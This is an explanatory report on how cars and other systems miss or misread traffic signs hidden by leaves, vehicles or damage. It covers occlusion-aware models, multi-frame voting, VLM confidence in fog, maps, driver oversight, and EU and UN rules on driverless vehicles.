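An ordinary classifier can treat leaves as if they were part of the sign. A part-based model, also called a compositional model, tries to avoid this by storing what each small area of each sign type should look like. For every area of the picture, it compares two explanations: the camera sees that part of the sign, or it sees something in front of it. If the areas are independent, the model can score each sign type as:

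score = sum over areas of log(the larger of P(area | part of this sign) and P(area | something in front))

When leaves match "something in front" best, that area adds the same amount to every type's score, so it no longer affects the choice.

Suppose leaves cover the lower left of the 5 on a 50 sign. A 5 differs from an 8 in being open at the upper right and the lower left. The visible gap at the upper right favours 50 over 80 by ten to one. But an ordinary classifier might treat the dark leaves as a stroke that closes the digit, and so as evidence of twenty to one for 80. The combined odds would then be two to one for 80. A part-based model that recognises the leaves as an obstruction excludes the second piece of evidence, so the odds remain ten to one for 50.

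The method can't resolve the half-covered 30 described earlier, because a good part-based model would give 30 and 80 equal scores. It could also make a mistake if the obstruction, such as a white sticker with a black line on it, looked like part of a sign.

Small signs are also difficult because their digits have hardly any separate parts to compare. On a sign 20 pixels wide, a digit of the size used earlier is less than five pixels wide. The model must also allow for parts moving and changing shape when a sign turns or bends. Researchers have tried such models mainly on cars and other everyday objects, which are larger in the picture and have more distinct parts, so the benefit for traffic signs is uncertain.

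### Combining several frames

A moving car gets several chances to read each sign. Suppose a classifier is right in 70 per cent of frames, and the software takes a majority vote over five frames. If the errors are independent, at least three of the five readings are right 84 per cent of the time.

Suppose that at one sign in five, a branch hides the important strokes during the whole approach, and the classifier gets every frame wrong. At the other signs it is right in 87.5 per cent of frames, so its accuracy over all frames is still 70 per cent. A majority vote over five frames is right at only 79 per cent of signs. Even a hundred frames could not raise this above 80 per cent, because every frame of a hidden sign would show the same branch.

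Voting can also give the wrong result when a sign is partly hidden until the last few frames. If a van's mirror covers part of a 30 sign for 20 frames, and the classifier reads 80 in each of them, a simple vote will return 80 even if the last seven frames are clear. Giving more weight to larger and clearer views reduces this problem, as does dropping old frames.

To combine frames, the software must first work out which boxes show the same sign. This is harder for signs than for most objects because a sign grows and moves across the picture faster and faster as the car approaches. Many standard trackers assume a constant speed. Lazar and colleagues tested two of them on the difficult drives mentioned earlier. The trackers raised precision from the single-frame detector's 66 per cent to between 70 and 72 per cent, but lowered recall from 73 per cent to 68 or 69.

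The study's own tracker makes two predictions for each sign, one assuming constant acceleration across the picture and the other allowing the acceleration to change. It also fills in short gaps between detections. Precision rose to 71 per cent and recall to 74 per cent. For every 1,000 times a sign appeared in a frame, false reports fell by a fifth, from about 375 to 300, but misses fell only from about 270 to 260. Tracking would probably help more with a sign hidden by a passing lorry than with one behind a hedge, but the study doesn't report the two cases separately.

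A larger test by the same team fits the idea that more frames help. The system missed 0.32 per cent of signs in towns and 1.16 per cent on motorways. It missed 0.27 per cent in heavy snow and 0.52 per cent in clear weather. Lazar and colleagues attribute both differences partly to slower driving, which keeps each sign in view for longer. But they didn't vary speed on the same road, so other differences between the drives may have contributed.

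Researchers have also found that some commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have read it, so an obstruction in the last few metres does not necessarily erase the reading.

### Detecting cover and declining to answer

If every view of a sign is poor, the software can try to detect the poor visibility. Lazar and colleagues adapted DINOv2, the general vision model mentioned earlier, to grade how much of each sign is hidden. They kept the original model fixed and trained a small set of extra weights on cropped pictures of signs.

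| Share of sign hidden | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72% | 74% |
| 25% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 52% | 57% |
| 75% | 44% | 36% |
| 100% | 58% | 59% |

The model correctly graded only 36 per cent of the signs that were three-quarters hidden, and when it gave that grade, it was right 44 per cent of the time. Some of these errors are less serious than they look, because even people find it hard to tell whether leaves hide half or three quarters of a sign.

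The model did much better when it only had to decide whether anything covered the sign. It detected 92 per cent of covered signs, and 93 per cent of the signs it marked as covered were in fact covered. The second figure depends heavily on the proportion of covered signs in the test. The published rates imply between three and four covered signs for every clear one, whereas most signs on real roads are clear.

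If 50 of every 1,000 signs were covered and the model made errors at the same rates, it would correctly mark 46 of the covered signs but also mark 247 of the 950 clear ones. About 84 per cent of its warnings would be false, and a car that ignored every marked sign would discard about a quarter of the clear signs.

Judging whether a sign is readable is more useful to the car, because a few leaves on the border don't stop a sign from being read. For this task, Lazar and colleagues added lidar, which helps identify the backs of signs because they reflect less of the laser light than the fronts. The system correctly labelled 93 per cent of readable signs and 90 per cent of unreadable ones. The unreadable group included blurred and weathered signs as well as partly hidden ones, so the accuracy for hidden signs alone could be higher or lower than 90 per cent. A 3 that leaves make look like an 8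 would be especially difficult to label correctly, since it may appear readable.

The software could instead use the classifier's confidence to decide whether to answer. If showing a wrong limit does ten times as much harm as showing none, the car should show a limit only when:

(1 − p) × 10 < 1, or p > 0.9

Here p is the probability that the answer is right. The rule works only if the model's confidence is close to that probability.

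Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested this with five small vision-language models and 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes. They added computer-generated fog, drew a red box around one object and asked the models to choose its name from four options. In their fog formula, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera is e^(−3.912 × z ÷ V), where z is the object's distance and V is the visibility. For an object 14 metres away, that share is 42 per cent when visibility is 62.5 metres and 3 per cent at 15.6 metres.

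One model, Qwen3-VL-2B, named 99 per cent of the objects in clear photographs. In fog with a visibility of 3.9 metres it named 25 per cent, no better than guessing, but its average confidence was still 0.80. In the thickest fog, four of the five models had average confidences between 0.68 and 0.84 while doing little or no better than chance. The fifth, SmolVLM2, became less confident as its accuracy fell, but it was underconfident even on clear pictures.

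Fauzan and Surya also checked the answers that three of the models gave with a confidence of at least 0.9 in fog or simulated water, when visibility was 15.6 metres or less. Only 45 to 50 per cent of these answers were right, so a car that applied the 90 per cent rule to such scores would show far too many wrong speed limits.

Letting the models decline to answer worked better. When the options included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", four models chose it for 85 to 97 per cent of foggy pictures with a visibility of 7.8 metres, and for no more than 4 per cent of clear ones. SmolVLM2, however, chose it for 96 per cent of clear pictures, which would make the model useless in a car. The wording also made a difference, as Qwen3-VL-2B chose the option for 85 per cent of the foggy pictures but for only 53 per cent when it read simply "I don't know".

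The form of the question had an even larger effect. When Fauzan and Surya asked a yes-or-no question about whether the box contained a particular object, the same four models declined to answer in at most 10 per cent of cases at that visibility, and they usually answered "no". Software that asks "Is this a 30 sign?" may therefore get a definite answer even when the number is invisible.

The visibility distances don't apply to signs behind leaves, because fog weakens the whole object, while a branch hides some strokes and others stay sharp. A control test with a plain grey picture is closer to a sign that a lorry hides completely. Qwen3-VL-2B had an average confidence of 0.82 on these blank pictures, so high confidence doesn't require any visible evidence, although the model chose the "too unclear" option for 85 per cent of them. A model may not classify a sharp picture of leaves as "unclear",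 so for covered signs the option should probably mention that something is in the way, though Fauzan and Surya did not test that wording.

### Maps and plausibility checks

A map can supply a permanent speed limit when the camera misses the sign. It can include a sign that leaves hide all summer, if the survey vehicle passed in winter. Since a map and a camera can fail for different reasons, using both should work better than using either alone.

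Suppose the camera is wrong at 10 per cent of places and the map at 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong at 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 per cent of places. But the errors often have a common cause. At new roadworks, the map may still hold the old limit, while lorries and barriers hide the temporary signs from the camera.

Suppose the camera is wrong at 10 per cent of places and the map at 5 per cent. If their errors were fully independent, both would be wrong at 0.5 per cent of places. But suppose, with the same overall error rates, that roadworks make up 5 per cent of places, and that the map is wrong at 80 per cent of them and the camera at half. Places with roadworks where both are wrong then make up 2 per cent of all places. If the remaining errors are spread independently over other roads, the total is about 2.1 per cent, four times the figure for full independence.

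Even with independent errors, using both sources doesn't automatically reduce the car's error rate to 0.5 per cent. At 14 per cent of places, exactly one of the camera and the map is wrong, and the car has to choose between them. If it always follows the map, it is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the same as without the camera. If it shows a limit only when the two agree, it shows one at no more than 86 per cent of places, and at most 0.6 per cent of those limits are wrong. An empty display at one place in seven may be acceptable for a dashboard warning, but a car that controls its own speed still needs a limit to follow there.

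A plausibility filter is a simpler countermeasure that checks the camera's reading against a list of speed limits used in the country. It would reject the 100 mph that cars displayed in Thatcham's test. The filter can't supply the correct limit, however, so the car still has to use the map, keep the previous limit or show nothing. It also accepts any misreading that matches a normal limit, such as when a 30 sign is read as 80. A stricter filter could reject 80 on a town street, but it would need a map or a view of the surroundings to establish that the car is in a town.

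Maps can also help discard signs meant for other roads. Lazar and colleagues first accepted every sign within 5 metres of a lane on the map, then added a check that the sign lay inside an area drawn around the lanes. The check raised the share of accepted signs that were relevant from 54 to 64 per cent. Both versions wrongly discarded 11 per cent of the relevant signs, so neither would be accurate enough by itself.

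None of these checks can supply a limit that is new, temporary or different from the one on the map. A 40 sign at roadworks is plausible whether the crew is still working or has gone and left the sign behind, so the car needs a recent report on whether work is continuing.

### Trimming, repair and automatic reporting

Cutting back a branch uncovers the sign for every driver and every make of car. The benefit depends on how quickly it happens. If leaves would otherwise hide a sign for 120 days a year, a crew that clears them after 15 days cuts that time by seven eighths, provided they don't grow back. Straightening a turned sign or replacing a bent one also removes the cause of the error. Lorries can still block a sign, so authorities can repeat it or mount it above the road.

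The main difficulty is finding the bad signs in time. Zhang and colleagues built a more complete inspection system for streets in Columbia, Missouri, around their vision-language models, which describe crooked and warped signs. A camera records how a sign looks by day, and lidar estimates how well it reflects headlights at night. The models describe the sign's legibility, colour, shape and surroundings, and the software converts these descriptions into scores that help the authority decide what to repair. The system rates branches across the edge of a sign as moderate obstruction and dense foliage as severe.

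The team trained the models on 647 pictures of undamaged signs and 706 of damaged ones. Of the damaged-sign pictures, 317 came from a public dataset, 300 were altered pictures of undamaged signs, and only 89 were the team's own photographs of damaged signs. The two best models' descriptions scored between 0.67 and 0.76 for similarity to the reference descriptions, where 1 is a perfect match. This score measures how closely the texts resemble each other, not how many hidden signs the system finds. "Leaves cover the border" and "leaves cover the number" are similar sentences, but only the second describes an urgent problem.

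The system flagged 68 of 462 signs for immediate replacement, all because they reflected too little light at night. This helps an authority that can't afford specialised meters, but it doesn't show that the system can find overgrown signs. Like Utah's vehicle survey, the system would also tend to miss completely hidden signs.

Ordinary cars could help find hidden signs by reporting each place where the map shows a sign but the camera doesn't detect one. A single report would be weak evidence, because lorries and glare also cause many misses. Suppose that 0.14 per cent of signs are hidden, as in Utah's vehicle survey, and that a car misses 10 per cent of clear signs and 95 per cent of hidden ones. By Bayes' rule, one miss raises the chance that the sign is hidden to only about 1 per cent. Three misses in a row raise it to 55 per cent, and five raise it to 99 per cent.

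That calculation again assumes independent errors. Five cars may all miss an unusual but visible sign if they run the same software, or face the same glare if they pass on the same sunny evening. Reports from different makes of car on different days would be stronger evidence, but they wouldn't show whether the sign was overgrown, turned, stolen or officially removed. Someone would still have to look at a picture or visit the site before sending a crew.

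## Using sign recognition where safety depends on it

Until a crew cuts back the plants covering a sign, cars will keep missing or misreading it. The harm depends on how the car uses the reading. A wrong speed limit on the dashboard may only annoy the driver, but if the car controls its own speed, the same error can make it brake on a motorway.

### The same error in different systems

A car may miss a 50 km/h sign hidden by a hedge at the start of a village, where the limit drops from 100. On a motorway with a limit of 110, it may mistake a 60 sign meant for an exit ramp for its own limit. Similarly, a phone that reads signs aloud to a blind pedestrian may miss a "footpath closed" sign or read out a diversion arrow that a road crew has left behind.

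| System | Missed sign | Wrongly applied sign | Who or what can catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard display | Shows 100 in the village | Shows 60 on the motorway | The driver |
| Cruise control that follows the displayed limit | Drives through the village at 100 | Brakes to 60 on the motorway | The driver, by taking over in time |
| Driverless vehicle | Drives through the village at 100 | Brakes to 60 on the motorway | A map, or software that checks the surroundings |
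| Phone aid for a blind pedestrian | The user walks towards the roadworks | The user crosses where there is no crossing | The user's cane, guide dog or hearing, or a passer-by |

A driver who sees houses will usually slow down whatever the display shows, but cruise control leaves less time to correct the error. Doyle (2026) reports in *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them* that some cars link speed assistance to adaptive cruise control, which can then keep the car within the detected limit. If a child steps into the road 40 metres ahead, and the driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops after 28 metres. At an initial speed of 100 km/h, the car is still travelling at about 88 km/h when it reaches the child.

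On the motorway, the danger is that the car will be hit from behind. If it slows at 3 metres per second squared, a driver following one second behind who doesn't react will hit it after about 4.5 seconds.

Reading a speed limit as higher than it is could make a car speed up. One driver told the consumer group Which? that her car had shown a limit of 80 mph in a 30 mph zone. The error is obvious on a display, but cruise control that adopted the number could accelerate towards 80 mph unless the software rejected it or the driver braked.

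A driverless vehicle has nobody on board to correct sign-reading errors. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets the EU's approval rules for such vehicles, allows a remote operator to help but not to drive. The remote operator is unlikely to catch a missed sign, because a sign the vehicle hasn't detected won't trigger a request for help.

Missing the sign can also weaken other protections. On urban and rural roads, the regulation requires a driverless vehicle to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view, but only at vehicle speeds of up to 60 km/h. That requirement would not cover a vehicle driving through the village at 100 km/h.

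A blind pedestrian using a phone to read signs has more time than a driver. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, while a person walking at 1.4 metres per second takes about seven. The pedestrian can also stop and take more pictures, but can't glance at the sign to check the phone's answer and may not know there is a sign. A cane can't reveal that an arrow on a sign is out of date, though it will find a barrier across a closed footpath.

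Feng and colleagues tested text-reading software with a fixed board and a straight path, so their results don't show how often such an aid would miss a sign on a busy pavement, or what the user would do next.

### How well drivers catch errors

Carmakers rely on the driver to correct both the display and the cruise control. UN rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also keep the driver responsible for controlling the car when a system both steers and controls speed. Under these rules, such systems assist the driver but never replace them.

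The evidence suggests that drivers are an unreliable safeguard. *Evidence review exploring human factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Cretch, Spray and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the UK Department for Transport, covers 59 studies of cars that steer and control their speed while the driver has to stay attentive. Drivers often overestimated what the systems could do. They paid less attention than when driving manually, and misplaced trust made them slower to respond. Attention may fall less when the car controls only its speed, because the driver still has to steer.

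A driver who pays less attention can cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose a car gets 10 per cent of speed-limit changes wrong and the driver notices nine in ten of these errors, so 1 per cent of changes end in an uncorrected error. A better system gets 5 per cent wrong, but the driver comes to trust it and notices only six errors in ten. Uncorrected errors then double to 2 per cent of changes.

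The driver and the camera can also miss a sign for the same reason. A hedge that hides a sign from the camera usually hides it from the driver too, and in the RAC survey most drivers noticed hidden signs only as they passed them. Drivers are better able to catch the mistake when the camera reads a sign meant for another road, because they can see which road they are on.

Other drivers switch the system off. In January 2025, Which? surveyed 1,561 British car owners and found that 46 per cent of those with speed assistance turned it off at least some of the time. Two months later, the road-safety charity Brake surveyed 2,016 drivers. In Brake's *Choosing a new vehicle*, 10.9 per cent said they had switched speed assistance off, but many who answered this question didn't have the feature. Going by the published counts, about a quarter of drivers with the feature had switched it off.

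The figure seems to be lower among German lorry drivers. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of the more than 500 drivers surveyed did not use their assistance systems continuously. According to the transport news site trans.info, 56 per cent did not regularly use lane-keeping assistance, compared with 16 per cent for speed assistance.

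It is unclear how much of this comes from misread signs. Thatcham's chief executive told Doyle that drivers turn off systems that misread limits, but most people in the Which? survey said they had turned speed assistance off because they didn't need it. In Brake's survey, 44 per cent of those who had switched it off found it annoying, but some of them may have been annoyed by correct warnings because they wanted to speed.

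Switching the system off stops the correct warnings as well as the false ones. A driver who turns it off after a wrong reading on the motorway gets no warning after missing a clearly visible 50 sign in the next village.

### Failures without a fault

A car can drive too fast because a hedge hides a sign, even when its camera, software and brakes all work as designed. A loose camera cable, by contrast, is a fault, and the car can usually detect the lost signal.

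Engineers treat hazards caused by faults separately from hazards that arise without one. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a car's electronics and software. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a working system isn't good enough for the situation or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways, a subject it calls "safety of the intended functionality". The EU's rules for driverless vehicles make the same distinction, and give missed and false detections as examples of hazards without a fault. Assessors of these vehicles must be competent in both standards, although the rules cite an earlier edition of ISO 21448.

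Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that can trigger dangerous behaviour, such as a hedge in front of a speed-limit sign. They estimate how often each condition occurs and how much harm it could do. If the risk is too high, they improve the system or restrict where and when it operates, then test it again. They also search for dangerous conditions that nobody has thought of. They may need long testing or reports from cars in use to discover, for example, that a smear of mud makes the system read a 3 as an 8 only when the sun is low.

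Restricting where a system operates works well for some hazards, such as snow, because a maker can decide that its vehicle won't drive in it. The EU's rules require the vehicle to detect when it is about to leave its permitted conditions. The things it must check include rain, snow, fog, light, lane markings and the type of road.

The condition of the signs isn't on that list, and a vehicle would find it hard to check. It can detect snow but not a completely hidden sign, unless a map shows where the sign should be. A maker could limit its vehicle to "roads with readable signs", but the vehicle wouldn't recognise every road that didn't meet this requirement.

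Stopping whenever a sign looks doubtful would create other dangers. When a driverless vehicle reaches the limits of the conditions it is permitted to drive in, it must stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Within that braking limit, stopping from 50 km/h takes at least 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. The EU's tests check that the vehicle doesn't block traffic by stopping too often.

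A geographical limit is more practical. The 2022 version of the EU's rules covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or route, and vehicles that park themselves. A company that runs a shuttle on ten kilometres of road can inspect every sign and record every permanent speed limit before the service starts. It then has to find out about new signs, such as those at roadworks, and about hedges that grow over existing ones.

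### What the rules for driverless vehicles require

The EU's regulation requires a driverless vehicle to obey traffic rules and applicable speed limits, and to respond to relevant traffic signs and roadworks. Unlike the rules for speed assistance, these duties have no exception for signs in poor condition. A vehicle that misses a 50 sign can therefore be in breach even if a hedge covered the sign.

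The required tests are less demanding. Testers must drive the vehicle past different speed-limit signs and through roadworks with temporary signs and cones, if its permitted conditions include these. The test description doesn't require them to cover, turn or misplace any signs. Another test includes a fallen traffic sign, but only as an obstacle the vehicle must not hit. The approval authority can add harder tests, including some with objects that are difficult to detect, so it partly determines how thoroughly a vehicle is tested on hidden signs.

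The regulation also lists events that the vehicle must record, such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and failures. It defines a failure as the result of a fault. If a vehicle drives through the village at 100 km/h because a hedge hid the sign, and nothing else happens, there may be no listed event to record. The maker has a wider duty to monitor safety, but it would need another way to find this error, such as comparing the vehicle's speed with the limit on an up-to-date map.

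The United Nations adopted rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, in two texts. One is a global technical regulation, which countries including the United States and China can write into their laws. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, lets participating countries recognise each other's approvals. According to the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that an official told AFP the regulation should enter into force in January 2027.

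In *UN automated driving regulation*, Gardner (2026) explains that the rules require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The maker demonstrates this with a safety case, a structured argument supported by simulations, track tests and driving on real roads. After approval, the maker must monitor its vehicles and report safety problems.

According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft that led to the global regulation required vehicles to detect and respond to whatever is relevant to driving, but set no numerical performance limits. It therefore set no minimum share of hidden signs that a vehicle must handle. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes both texts as relying more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

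A careful driver can read a 50 sign with leaves across its border, so a vehicle that can't needs another way to be equally safe. When a lorry hides the sign completely, the driver can't read it either, but may slow down on seeing houses and a school. The safety case should therefore cover what the vehicle does when it has no reading, as well as how often it reads signs correctly.

Governments are still working out how to apply the rules. The UN documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) include guidance from November 2026 on the evidence that manufacturers should provide. Britain has suggested considering new requirements for vehicles that don't receive the expected remote support. Japan has asked how the rules should treat vehicles in which a single AI model handles everything from perceiving the road to choosing how to drive. These vehicles rely less on detailed maps, so they are cheaper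 to introduce in new places, but they may have no second source for the speed limit when the camera can't detect a sign.

### How many hidden signs a test needs

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its vehicle fails at fewer than one in 1,000 hidden signs. Failure should mean driving at an unsafe speed or breaking the rule on the sign, rather than failing to read it, since no camera can read a sign behind a lorry.

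If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of passing n hidden signs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

The vehicle has to pass about 3,000 hidden signs without a failure to lower the bound to 1 in 1,000. If one sign in 50 is hidden, the vehicle will pass about 150,000 signs in total. Only 0.14 per cent of signs in Utah's vehicle survey had an obstructed view, and at that rate the total would exceed two million.

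| Failure rate to rule out | Hidden signs without a failure | Signs passed if 1 in 50 is hidden | Signs passed if 0.14% are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15,000 | 210,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150,000 | 2.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.5 million | 21 million |

At two signs per kilometre, a car would have to drive 75,000 kilometres to pass 150,000 signs. If one sign in 50 were hidden, it would pass about 80 hidden signs in 2,000 kilometres, the minimum distance in Euro NCAP's tests. Even if the system handled all 80 without a failure, that would show only that its failure rate on hidden signs was below about 4 per cent.

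A vehicle that is better than the target can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the target rate, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing a test of 3,000 hidden signs without a failure. After one failure, the maker needs to test about 4,700 hidden signs in total to support the same claim.

The trials also have to be different enough to count as independent. Driving past the same 30 overgrown signs 100 times gives little evidence about other overgrown signs. If the maker changes the recognition software, it has to either repeat the test or show that the earlier results still apply.

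Makers can drive less by going straight to signs they know are hidden, but this leaves out signs that nobody has noticed. Simulation costs even less, but it has to reproduce the effect of real leaves and vans. Three thousand simulated signs with white boxes over them would be poor evidence, because Kassaw and colleagues found that such boxes impaired most networks less than real obstructions did.

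A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high. The EU's rules suggest a target of one death per 10 million hours of driving, from all causes. Suppose a vehicle passes one hidden sign an hour, and its maker assigns a tenth of the permitted risk to hidden signs. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, no more than one failure in 100,000 can lead to a death if the vehicle is to stay within that share. Whether that is realistic depends on how well the vehicle avoids collisions after missing the sign. The maker can't easily check the overall target by driving either, because the same formula requires 30 million hours without a death.

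### Who should deal with badly kept signs

One argument for making the vehicle's maker responsible is that the maker chooses to put the vehicle on the road, decides where it will operate and can inspect those roads first. Road authorities have never kept every sign readable, and people manage to drive anyway. Lorries will also block signs however well an authority maintains them. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles make the maker responsible for overall safety throughout the system's life, even after an authority has approved it.

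The case for making road authorities responsible is that a hidden sign already endangers everyone. An hour spent trimming a hedge also saves each vehicle maker from solving the same problem separately. Only the authority knows for certain which temporary limits are in force. If a crew puts up a new 40 sign behind a parked van and tells nobody, a vehicle may have no way to determine the limit.

Each argument is right about different errors. A maker should have to handle dented signs, a few leaves and signs meant for another road, because an attentive driver can. It should also have to handle completely hidden permanent signs, since it can record their limits before the vehicle enters service. For new and temporary limits, the authority should publish the location and dates in a form that vehicles can use, and remove the signs when the work ends.

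The maker still needs a plan for when the authority doesn't do this. A driverless vehicle has no driver to notice a sign that the system misses. If the rules for driverless vehicles excluded overgrown signs, as the speed-assistance rules do, a pedestrian in the village would bear the risk.
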